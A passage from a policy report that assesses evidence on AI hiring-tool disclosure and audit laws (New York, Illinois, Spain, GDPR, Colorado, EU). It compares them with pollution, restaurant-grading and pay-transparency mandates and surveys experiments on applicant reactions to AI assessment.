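*Null Compliance* concludes that researchers cannot know whether New York's law is reducing discrimination, increasing it or only making it harder to monitor. The standard approach would be to compare New York with similar cities before and after July 2023:

effect of the law = change in New York − change in the comparison cities

Suppose New York employers invited 20% of Black applicants to interview in 2022 and 23% in 2024, while the figure in the other cities rose from 20% to 22%. The estimated effect would be one percentage point.

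That calculation is valid only if New York would otherwise have changed as much as the other cities did, which is doubtful. New York employers had to state pay ranges in job adverts from November 2022, and this alone could have changed who applied. Chicago would be a poor comparison because Illinois has its own law on AI interviews. The start date is also unclear, since a cautious employer could have dropped its tool during the long wait before July 2023.

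Most employers rent their tools from vendors, which causes another difficulty. If a vendor improved its model because of New York's law, applicants in Boston would probably get the better model too. Comparing the two cities could then show no effect even though the law had worked.

Null compliance makes the problem much worse, because a researcher does not know which New York employers the law covers. Suppose it covers one employer in ten, and raises the share of Black applicants that covered employers invite to interview from 20% to 22%. Averaged over all employers, the rise is 0.2 percentage points. If researchers could identify the covered employers, they would need roughly 12,500 applications in each of four groups (New York and elsewhere, before and after the law) for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Without that information, they would need about 1.25 million in each group, because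 detecting an effect a tenth of the size takes a hundred times the data. Both figures assume that applications are independent of one another, which is optimistic.

Vendors' records are probably the most promising source. If records like those from pymetrics ran to 2025, a researcher could use them to compare one employer's jobs in New York with its jobs elsewhere. However, they would not include applicants to employers that had stopped using the tool. Only those employers' own hiring records could show how these applicants fared.

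A study's findings also depend on which outcome it measures. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examines the records of Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency. Women made up 51.5% of the people who registered and 49.8% of those hired, an impact ratio of about 0.93. But the ratio by sex for shortlisting was 0.79 for mid-salary jobs and 0.76 for full-time jobs. A before-and-after study that looked only at total hires could miss a change in shortlisting. The same paper describes all 391 employers in the Cornell count as covered by Local Law 144, although nobody knows whether they all are.

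### Estimates for Spain, Illinois and the GDPR

The causal research on Spain's rider law concerns the employment status of couriers. The study by Dolado, Jánez and Wellschmied estimates the effect of presuming that couriers are employees, not the effect of telling a works council how an algorithm works.

Separating the effect of the algorithm clause from that of the rest of the law would be difficult because both took effect on the same day. The clause also applied to every industry across the country, so there is no obvious group of exempt Spanish companies to use as a comparison. A researcher could compare companies with and without elected representatives, but those with representatives tend to be larger and more unionised. It would also help to know which companies use algorithms to manage staff, but Spain has no registry of them.

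Researchers have even less data for Illinois. They could compare it with neighbouring states, but would have to find out which employers analyse video interviews with AI, and the state's own file is empty.

Many economists have studied the GDPR, mostly as a whole. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) attributed the exit of about a third of the apps on Google's Play Store to the GDPR. Studies of this type don't isolate the effect of the right to an explanation, which is a small part of the regulation.

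### What applicants do when they learn about AI

Experiments can isolate the moment when an applicant receives a notice. In *Behavioral Responses to Algorithmic Matching*, Bana and Boudreau (2023) emailed job recommendations to 4,534 students through a US university's platform for short-term work. Some emails attributed the match to an AI algorithm, some to the employer, and some gave no source. To avoid deception, the researchers had employers choose keywords and then matched these to LinkedIn profiles, so both attributions were true.

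About 8.2% of the students clicked on the job. Mentioning AI lowered the click rate by 2.3 percentage points, or 28% of that base rate, while naming the employer made almost no difference. (The paper's introduction gives the fall as 8.2 points, apparently confusing it with the base rate.) Clicking is much less than applying, but the students had nothing else to do at that stage, so the estimate of the email's effect is fairly clean.

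The reason for the fall is less clear. Students outside science and engineering reacted most strongly, which the researchers took as a sign of dislike or distrust of algorithms. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, which appears to be a later version of the same study with 4,562 jobseekers, puts more weight on expectations. Applicants may reason that a machine can invite far more people than a recruiter can, so their own chances are lower. If so, the notice helps them judge the competition but not whether the tool is fair.

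Two experiments with real vacancies produced different results. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, advertised for a web developer in the winter of 2021–22 and invited all 726 applicants to answer written interview questions. They told some applicants that AI would assess their answers and others that a hiring team would.

| Applicants who completed the interview | Told a hiring team would assess it | Told AI would assess it |
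|---|---|---|
| Women | 52% | 69% |
| Men | 60% | 48% |
| All | 58% | 53% |

The overall difference was not statistically significant, but women and men reacted in opposite ways, and that difference was significant. In a separate survey of 129 people in the tech workforce, women were more likely than men to expect bias from human assessors and less from AI, which fits the idea that women saw AI as the fairer judge. Only about 170 women took part in the experiment, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

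The same pattern did not appear in a larger experiment. For *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) advertised three tech jobs in 2024 and invited 2,535 applicants to record an interview, again varying who would assess it. The completion rate was 3 percentage points lower when applicants expected AI to assess them, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17). The researchers found no sign that men and women preferred different kinds of assessment.

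This is the closest test of the Illinois notice, which also concerns AI and recorded interviews. It suggests that the recording matters far more than the AI. 40% of applicants completed a recorded interview, compared with 68% of the 94 people invited to a live online one. In a control group that had to click a link to confirm their interest, 85% did so. A law requiring employers to tell applicants who would assess the recording would have little effect if most applicants had already dropped out because they had to make one.

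However, unlike the notice Illinois requires, the experiment's notice did not include a request for consent or a list of the characteristics the software would assess. Adding either could deter more people.

Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke (2026), in *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, ran an online experiment with an invented job competition. Participants wrote an application, then decided whether to submit it under each of four arrangements: a human assessor, ChatGPT, and two combinations of human and ChatGPT assessment. Compared with a human assessor, ChatGPT alone reduced applications by 4.6 percentage points among women and 3.2 among men. The combined arrangements also reduced applications.

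Women who disliked competition were the most likely to hold back when AI was involved, even though ChatGPT gave their applications the best scores of any group. A notice could lead some people to avoid the assessor that would have favoured them. But each participant compared all four arrangements, which probably made the differences more noticeable than they would be to someone reading a single advert.

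In *AI assessment changes human behavior* (2025), Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse found that people emphasized their analytical side and downplayed emotion and intuition when they thought AI would assess them. A notice that names the characteristics the software assesses could help applicants who would otherwise guess wrongly about what it rewards.

### Whether applicants would choose a human

In a field experiment by Jabarian and Henkel, either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent interviewed 70,000 job applicants. Some 78% preferred the AI, according to BNP Paribas Fortis' *AI on the Labour Market*. Human recruiters still made the hiring decisions, so the preference applied only to the interview.

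People tend to prefer the opposite when the question is who decides. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) showed 1,919 US job seekers pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather face. The researchers varied each feature at random to estimate how much it raised the chance that people chose a system. The right-hand column below compares these features with the four mandates.

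| Feature of the hiring system | Increase in the chance of being chosen | Whether the four mandates provide it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of qualified applicants wrongly rejected, rather than 30% | 28.5 points | None sets an accuracy standard |
| A human makes the final decision | 27.2 points | GDPR, with exceptions |
| Human review after a rejection | 15.6 points | GDPR, for solely automated decisions under a contract or consent |
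| Human assessment available from the start | 12.9 points | New York requires instructions for requesting an alternative, but no alternative |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 points | GDPR for certain decisions; Illinois in general terms |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 points | New York |

The bias audit, which New York made compulsory, comes last on this list. An effect of 6.8 points means that people chose systems with an audit about 53% of the time and systems without one about 47%. So job seekers value an audit a little, but they value a person who can reconsider their application much more.

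Respondents made hypothetical choices with no income at stake, and they could not reject both systems. They also learned only that an audit existed, and might have reacted strongly to a published impact ratio of 0.5 for their own group. Local Law 144 relies on people using impact ratios to decide where to apply, but none of these experiments gave people real ratios for competing employers and then observed where they applied.

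A smaller piece of evidence on audits points the same way. Page Center's *Communicating with job candidates about the ethical use of AI* describes a study of job adverts that discussed hiring bias. In the study, a company's policy of sharing information about its AI with candidates did more to increase their trust in the company than a third-party audit did. Trust is an awkward measure of whether a disclosure law works, though, because a good law should sometimes lower it.

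The experiments probably overstate how much New York's notice affects applicants. Participants received a short message that they could hardly avoid, whereas a New York employer may put a general statement on its careers page, where an applicant may never see it and so not be put off. The text reproduced by AGORA also lets an employer disclose the type and source of the data, and its data retention policy, within 30 days of a written request instead of posting them on its website.

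### Who gains if an employer drops its tool

Columbia News Service reported that some employers responded to Local Law 144 by avoiding AEDTs. Whether this helps applicants depends on how recruiters compare with the software they replace. The experiments on tech hiring offer some evidence on this.

In the 2024 experiment, professional assessors gave women lower scores than men when they could see applicants' names, and equal scores when they couldn't. The gap also disappeared when they saw the names alongside scores from the AI tool. In the later experiment, four experienced recruiters and a widely used commercial tool independently scored 1,019 recorded interviews. The share of women was over 10 percentage points higher on shortlists based on the tool's scores than on the recruiters' shortlists, and the share of applicants from under-represented racial groups, mostly Black and Hispanic, was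 over 7 points higher.

The tool's scores were also at least twice as good at predicting how applicants fared over the next year. This measure is rough because the researchers used LinkedIn to check whether applicants had found a new job or held a senior one, and didn't measure how well they performed. Four recruiters are also a small sample.

Still, the results show that going back to recruiters can hurt the groups Local Law 144 is supposed to protect. Other tools may well be worse than the recruiters they replace, and pymetrics' models had adverse impact on Black applicants in about a tenth of the positions tested. Counting every abandoned AEDT as a success would assume that these groups fare better without the tool, which is what an evaluation needs to test.

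### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on audit mandates comes from industrial pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

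Half of the plants kept the usual system, in which each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For the other half, the researchers changed several things together. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also tied auditors' pay to accuracy.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, but 59% actually did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. The new arrangements made auditors about 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely. The plants then cut their emissions by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

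New York resembles the old Gujarat system in the respect that mattered most, because employers choose and pay their auditors and nobody routinely repeats the calculations. The law bans financial ties, but the employer is still the client. This does not show that auditors of hiring tools falsify results. But they report choosing which records to include and having clients who supply the data themselves, and these practices create similar opportunities to do so.

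A researcher could look for the same clustering in New York, just above 0.8. Clustering there would be harder to interpret than in Gujarat, because a vendor may legitimately adjust its model until it passes. *Null Compliance* cites the Gujarat study as an example of false reporting but could not determine whether any had occurred in the audits it collected.

The analogy is weaker for what happened after the audits improved. Gujarat had legal limits on emissions and a regulator that could close a plant, so an honest report could get a polluter shut down. Local Law 144 sets no such limit, so better auditors would probably make its published ratios more accurate without forcing anyone to act on them. The experiment also changed how auditors were assigned, paid and supervised all at once, so its results don't show which of these changes New York should copy.

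### Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles

For years, the standard example of a disclosure law that worked was Los Angeles County's 1998 requirement that restaurants display the A, B or C from their hygiene inspection in the window. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) compared the county with the rest of California and found that inspection scores rose, customers became more responsive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%.

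The last finding matters most, because inspectors may become more generous when they know that a B will drive customers away, but later evidence did not support it. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) added more years of hospital data and reports of illness, and found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck southern California shortly before the grades arrived. Illness then fell back, and it fell by a similar amount in nearby counties that had not changed their grading.

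This weakens the case for consumer-facing disclosure and should also caution anyone evaluating Local Law 144. When a study compares a city with its surroundings, the effect of an unrelated event can look convincingly like the effect of a law, and several such events affected hiring in 2023, including the arrival of generative AI.

Even if the restaurant grades had worked as Jin and Leslie thought, New York's audits would share few of their advantages. A diner sees one letter at the door while choosing where to eat and can go next door instead, whereas an applicant has to search a website for a table of ratios and then decide whether to give up a chance of a job. Public inspectors also visit every restaurant, so diners can infer something from a missing card.

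### Pay-gap reports in Denmark

Denmark's pay statistics law is a better match for workplace disclosure. From 2007, companies with at least 35 employees had to give staff figures on pay by sex, if they had enough men and women in the same type of job. Bennedsen, Simintzi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Firms Respond to Gender Pay Gap Transparency?*, compared companies just above this threshold with slightly smaller, exempt ones.

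The gap between men's and women's pay narrowed by about 2 percentage points, or 13% of its previous level, mainly because men's pay grew more slowly. Productivity fell somewhat, but the smaller wage bill offset this and profits did not change. Whether this counts as an improvement depends on whether the aim was to raise women's pay or to make pay more equal.

The Danish result did not recur under a similar law in Austria, which required larger companies to prepare internal pay reports from 2011. *Does Pay Transparency Affect the Gender Wage Gap?* (Gulyas, Seitz and Sinha, 2023) found no discernible effect on men's or women's wages, with estimates precise enough to rule out the gap narrowing by more than 0.4 percentage points.

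Researchers could measure the effects of both laws. Coverage depended on headcount, so they knew which companies had to report, and government records gave them everyone's pay, including at exempt companies. They have neither advantage in studying the four AI mandates.

### Which features the AI mandates share

The older mandates differ from one another as much as they differ from the AI laws. The table covers five features that could explain whether a disclosure has an effect.

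| Mandate | Simple, comparable score | Central record | Who produces the figures | Checks on accuracy | Who can act on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, as reformed | Readings against a legal limit | Regulator's files | Auditors assigned at random | Repeat measurements | Regulator |
| Los Angeles | One letter | County inspections | Public inspectors | Regular inspections | Diners |
| Denmark | Pay by sex and job | None for the public | Employer or statistics office | Payroll records | Staff and managers |
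| New York | Ratios, with varying data and methods | None | Auditor the employer chooses and pays | Rare | Applicants, agencies, lawyers |
| Illinois | Counts by race | State department | Employer | None specified | Governor and legislature |
| Spain | None | None | Employer | Labour Inspectorate | Works council |
| GDPR | None | None | Organisation that holds the data | Regulator or court, usually after a complaint | The individual |

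No single feature guarantees success. Los Angeles had nearly all of these features, but its apparent effect on illness disappeared under closer study. Pay changed in Denmark even though it had no public register or independent auditor, possibly because managers could act on the figures without waiting for pressure from customers or applicants.

Spain's clause is the closest to the Danish law, since both give information to people inside the company who already deal with management. But Danish staff received a number directly relevant to their pay, while a Spanish works council may receive a list of variables and weights and would still have to work out which employees the algorithm disadvantages. The comparison with Denmark would be much closer if councils also received results by sex, such as the average hours or bonus the software gave to women and men.

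## Explanations of the results and the design of later laws

People who have studied or worked under the early mandates give three explanations for the modest results. Some say that lawmakers drafted the laws badly, so employers could decide for themselves whether they were covered, and readers could not compare what employers published. Others blame weak enforcement, which made it riskier to publish a bad result than to publish nothing. A third group thinks that disclosure achieves little unless someone has the power to make a company act on it. Many employers instead argue that much of their software is rightly out of scope and that the burden of complying outweighs the benefits.

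The explanations overlap, and *Auditing Work* draws on all three. But they suggest different remedies, and later laws have chosen differently among them.

### Narrow triggers and missing registers

Gerchick and colleagues end their study of New York's audits with ten recommendations for future laws, most of them about drafting.

| Recommendation | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Publish all audits in one official repository, and at a standard address on employers' websites | Finding the audits took hundreds of hours |
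| Keep old audits online | Some employers overwrote them |
| Use a standard, machine-readable format with version numbers and dates | Readers could not tell whether a tool had changed |
| Cover more groups, such as disabled, older and pregnant applicants | The law covers only sex and race |
| Give auditors more access to the tool | Auditors struggled to get data |
| Report how applicants of unknown race or sex fared | Most audits lacked data on some applicants |
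| Explain any pooling and measure gaps across the whole range of scores | Pooling and the median can hide a disparity |
| Set guidelines for an auditor's verdict | Some auditors invented their own |
| Name who reviews the results and how the company responds | Outsiders could not see any response |
| Require a registered audit before use, and penalise missing ones visibly | The researchers knew of no enforcement |

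An official repository would remove the need to search hundreds of websites, but it would not resolve null compliance, because employers that consider themselves exempt would still disclose nothing. To resolve that, the law would also have to require a short declaration from every employer that uses hiring software, including those that think their tool is out of scope.

There is good evidence that the definition matters. *Auditing Work* identified no product that fully replaces human judgement in hiring, so the law's reach depended on the words "substantially assist". After DCWP narrowed that phrase, some employers put their audits aside, although they had presumably not changed their tools.

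However, more broadly worded laws have also had disappointing results. Spain's clause covers any algorithm that affects working conditions, but there is still little evidence of what it has achieved. Anyone can request their data under the GDPR, yet in most tests about a fifth of organisations never replied. Gerchick and colleagues expect that even adopting all ten of their recommendations would probably not be enough to make audits effective.

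### Weak enforcement and the risk of publishing

*Auditing Work* calls enforcement a primary driver of compliance, and New York had very little of it. The State Comptroller found that DCWP had received two complaints in two years.

Another reason employers published too few audits is that disclosing a low ratio could invite a lawsuit costing far more than the city's fines. Vendors had an incentive to publish, because a good audit helps sell a product. *Auditing Work* found 19 audits early on, five of them from vendors, which the law did not require to publish.

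Lawmakers could raise the fines, or they could make honest disclosure less risky by giving an employer time to fix a disparity before anyone could use its published audit in court. But some auditors saw lawsuits and regulatory action as the main way an audit could help applicants, and a grace period would weaken both.

Stricter enforcement of Local Law 144 would also have limited effects, because the law does not require employers to act on a bad audit result. Gerchick and colleagues point out that a different body, the city's Commission on Human Rights, enforces the ban on discrimination. In the European cases where pressure from authorities seems to have changed a company's practices, that pressure also went beyond disclosure. Glovo faced prosecution over its couriers' employment status, and regulators investigated Uber partly for letting software suspend drivers.

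### Information without the power to act

*Auditing Work* attributes much of the failure to a "faulty transparency-driven theory of change". Lawmakers expected that, without limits on the tools themselves, a market for audits would spread good practice and informed job seekers would push employers towards fairer tools. Several auditors doubted that applicants could exert that pressure.

The paper recommends that future laws make employers and vendors share responsibility, guarantee auditors access to data, and set professional standards with a body to oversee them. One interviewee proposed that vendors publish the audits of every employer using their tools. This would let readers compare how the same software performs at different companies.

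A regulator with the power to act also needs evidence to support its decisions. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, by the computer scientists Cen and Alur, discusses what an auditor has to see to provide that evidence. An auditor could examine the training data, the training procedure, the model's basic structure or the finished model. Cen and Alur argue that the first three cannot establish how the model behaves, because the same data and procedure can produce many different models.

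They therefore want auditors to have at least "black-box access", meaning that auditors can submit any input to the finished tool and see the output, but not the code. They compare this to crash-testing a car. An auditor could submit the same CV under a man's name and a woman's name and compare the scores. New York's auditors mostly analyse records of past applicants, which the client or vendor supplies. Black-box access would make auditors less dependent on those records and protect trade secrets, but it would not reveal the developers' intentions or what recruiters do with the scores.

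Cen and Alur also propose treating an audit as a statistical test, in which the law sets the presumption that holds until the data show otherwise. This presumption matters when there are few applicants. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.9, but the data are compatible with an underlying ratio anywhere from about 0.67 to 1.2.

| What the law presumes | What the data would have to show | Result |
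|---|---|---|
| The tool treats men and women equally | A difference too large to be chance | The tool passes |
| The tool falls short of the four-fifths rule | A ratio reliably above 0.8 | The tool fails |

The employer would need roughly 430 men and 430 women, selected at the same rates, to pass the second test at the usual 5% significance level. Local Law 144 mentions statistical significance but does not specify which of these presumptions applies. It can omit this because a poor result has no consequences under the law. A law that required employers to withdraw failing tools would have to specify a presumption, and that choice would decide many cases.

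Requiring employers to act on the results is not always necessary, and it can do harm if the metric is poor. Denmark's pay reports narrowed the pay gap although the law did not require companies to change anyone's pay. In the earlier example of pooled data, an employer had a ratio of 0.43 even though it selected both groups at the same rate within each job. A law that forced it to drop the tool would penalise it for a statistical artefact, and its recruiters might then treat applicants less fairly than the software had.

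### The employers' case

Crenshaw (2026) presents the business case on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. The comments concern Colorado's new law, but the arguments also apply to New York.

The Chamber argues that software applying a fixed cut-off chosen by people should be out of scope because it exercises no discretion. It also objects to treating a decision as influenced by software merely because it matches the software's output, since a competent reviewer will often reach the same answer independently. It considers some duties unworkable, such as naming every source of personal data that a vendor used, and complains that Colorado has not published an estimate of compliance costs.

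Parts of this argument are convincing. Few people would want a yearly audit of a question about driving licences, and some of the 23 employers that told the Cornell researchers they were exempt were surely right. The benefits are also uncertain, since nobody has shown that any of the four mandates made hiring fairer. But the claim that the costs exceed the benefits is unproven, because there is no measure of either.

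The argument about cut-offs is weaker. A manager can choose a cut-off that excludes most older applicants, and those applicants are no better off than if software had chosen it. The employer is best placed to prove independent agreement. It could have recruiters judge a sample of applications without seeing the scores, then check how often they make the same decisions after seeing the scores.

### What later laws change

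The table compares four later laws and a New York State bill.

| Law or bill | Who receives information | Who enforces it | What a company must do beyond disclosure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois HB 3773 | Applicants and employees | State human rights agency; individuals can sue | Avoid AI uses that have a discriminatory effect | In force since January 2026 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | People the decision affects | Attorney general only | Offer human review where commercially reasonable | Starts 1 January 2027 |
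| New York AI Act (bill) | Attorney general and affected people | Attorney general; individuals could sue | Prevent discrimination and commission audits | Had not passed by the end of 2025 |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Workers, their representatives and authorities | National authorities | Have a person decide on dismissals; fix or drop discriminatory systems | Four countries met the 2 December deadline |
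| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Regulators, employers and affected people | Mainly national authorities | Manage risks and ensure human oversight | Hiring rules start 2 December 2027 |

### Colorado's retreat and its wider trigger

The design of Colorado's original AI Act of 2024 was close to the view that disclosure must be paired with a duty to act. The act aimed to prevent discrimination and required companies to assess and manage the risks of their systems. It also required developers to maintain a public inventory of their systems and report known discrimination risks to the attorney general within 90 days, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape*.

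Colorado's AI Act never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and the attorney general agreed not to enforce it for the time being. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) notes that President Trump had singled out the act in a December 2025 executive order, which set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) also mentions wider concern about overregulation. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement that omits the impact assessments, the inventory and the reports.

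Colorado's replacement law again relies on disclosure, but its drafters learned from the wording of New York's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the new law covers software whose output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome. New York's law does not cover an employer that gives a CV score the same weight as the recruiter's impression, but Colorado's probably would.

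Colorado's interim draft rules would also make it harder for a company to declare itself exempt. If a decision-maker reviewed the software's output and the decision agreed with it, the rules would presume that the software influenced the decision. The company could rebut this, for example by showing that the reviewer independently examined substantial information. The Chamber wants this presumption removed. Putting the burden on the company makes sense because an applicant cannot see what the reviewer did.

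Within 30 days, a rejected applicant must also receive a notice that explains the decision and the software's role in it. The applicant can ask to correct inaccurate data and can ask for a review by a trained person who has the authority to overturn the decision and may not simply defer to the software. Vendors must give employers the documentation they need to meet these duties. The draft rules would also entitle people to see their score, although the Chamber argues that this would expose proprietary models.

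These notices could address one cause of the lack of complaints in New York, since applicants would at least know that software had counted against them. But the law does not require figures by sex or race, so a woman might learn why the software marked her down without learning that it marks down most women.

Enforcement may be as weak as it was in New York. Applicants cannot sue under the law, and until 2030 companies normally get 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can act. His department has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, but the Chamber wants a binding delay of at least 12 months. EPIC, the campaign group that complained about HireVue, asked for stronger rules at the same stage. xAI had signalled that it would challenge the replacement too, but in late November *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave 1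 January 2027 as the start date.

California's new rules on automated decisions start on the same day but apply much more narrowly, only when a company makes a significant decision without human involvement. The rules don't cover a decision if a human reviewer understands the output, considers other relevant information and has authority to change the result. This definition is clearer than the GDPR's "solely", but it lets companies avoid the rules in a similar way.

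### Illinois and New York State

Illinois's HB 3773 better fits the view that information alone is not enough. It amends the state's Human Rights Act to prohibit employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect in recruitment, promotion, discipline or dismissal. It also bans using postcodes as a stand-in for race or other protected characteristics. Employers must tell people that they use AI for these purposes, and the ban applies even if a recruiter also reads the CV.

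An employer therefore can't comply by disclosing a disparity and carrying on. But the law requires no audit and no published results, so someone who suspects discrimination starts with little more than a notice. They may need a lawsuit to get the figures, much as Derek Mobley did against Workday. HB 3773 also leaves the older video-interview law in place, including its reporting requirement, under which the state received no reports in the first three years.

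New York State legislators have proposed several bills that would fill gaps in the city's law. The most ambitious, the New York AI Act, would require independent audits of systems used in important decisions, with reports to the attorney general. It would also prohibit algorithmic discrimination and let people sue. Unlike the city's law, it would apply to developers as well as the companies that use their systems.

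### The EU's platform rules and the delay to its AI Act

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, goes furthest in helping people act on what they learn. Platforms must inform workers, their representatives and public authorities about the systems that monitor and manage the work, as Lexgo's *New EU directive impacting digital platforms and individuals working for them* explains. Only a person may decide to suspend or dismiss a worker. If a review finds a high risk of discrimination, the platform must take steps to remove that risk, which can mean changing the system or dropping it.

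The directive also addresses weaknesses that limited Spain's clause. Its rules on algorithms cover self-employed workers, who have no works council, and countries must give equal protection to people who work through subcontractors. A platform with more than 250 workers in a country must pay reasonable costs for an expert to help the workers' representatives. An expert could greatly help a council that receives a list of variables and weights but has no one who can interpret it.

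*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) lends some support to the case for human decisions. It cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing. A notice explaining the deactivation would not have restored the income they lost in the meantime.

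All but four EU countries missed the 2 December 2026 deadline for writing the directive into national law, according to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline*. Simet and Bacciarelli name Italy, Slovakia and Estonia, and Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, appears to add Lithuania. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Workers in the late countries generally can't enforce the directive against a private platform. The Commission can take those governments to court, but that would probably take years.

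The EU's AI Act covers employers in general. It treats most software that ranks applicants or manages workers as high-risk and places the heaviest duties on vendors, including risk management, documentation and registration in an EU database. As passed in 2024, it also requires a vendor that considers its tool exempt from the high-risk rules to register that claim. Such declarations could reduce null compliance, though private employers do not have to register which tools they use.

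These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and credit, according to The National Law Review. The same amendment widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, as described in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). That could help with the missing data that undermined most of New York's audits.

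The amendment was part of a larger package that the Commission proposed in November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Another part would change the GDPR to let organisations refuse or charge for an access request if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than protecting their data. The July amendment did not include this change.

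The Court of Justice already allows companies to refuse access requests that people make only to create a compensation claim. A broader exception could restrict the most productive uses of the right of access. Uber drivers used access requests to build a complaint, couriers to check their working hours, and content moderators to obtain their contracts. A company could argue that all of them were really pursuing an employment dispute.

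### Disclosure laws for the most capable models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies disclosure to a different problem, the risk that the most capable AI models will contribute to a catastrophe. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report on each new model when they release it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and creates an oversight office. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

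These laws largely avoid null compliance. Few companies have the money and computing power to qualify, and most of them are well known. If one publishes no framework, a journalist can notice within minutes and ask why. Researchers could also calculate a compliance rate, which nobody has managed to do for New York City's employers. Companies must report incidents to a state office designated to receive them, and California protects employees who report serious dangers.

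SB 53 also requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so a published promise has legal force. But each company writes its own promises, and the law sets no maximum level of risk, just as Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. A developer can therefore reduce its risk of a breach by promising little. The requirement may also discourage candour, because a company that commits to a precise safety test takes a greater legal risk than one that promises to act responsibly.

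Regulators also depend heavily on what developers tell them. SB 53 does not require an independent audit, and its maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to be subject to its main duties. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act goes further and requires yearly independent audits, according to a brief Taiwanese news report, *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026). If developers choose and pay those auditors, the audits will have the same conflict of interest that made pollution audits in Gujarat unreliable.
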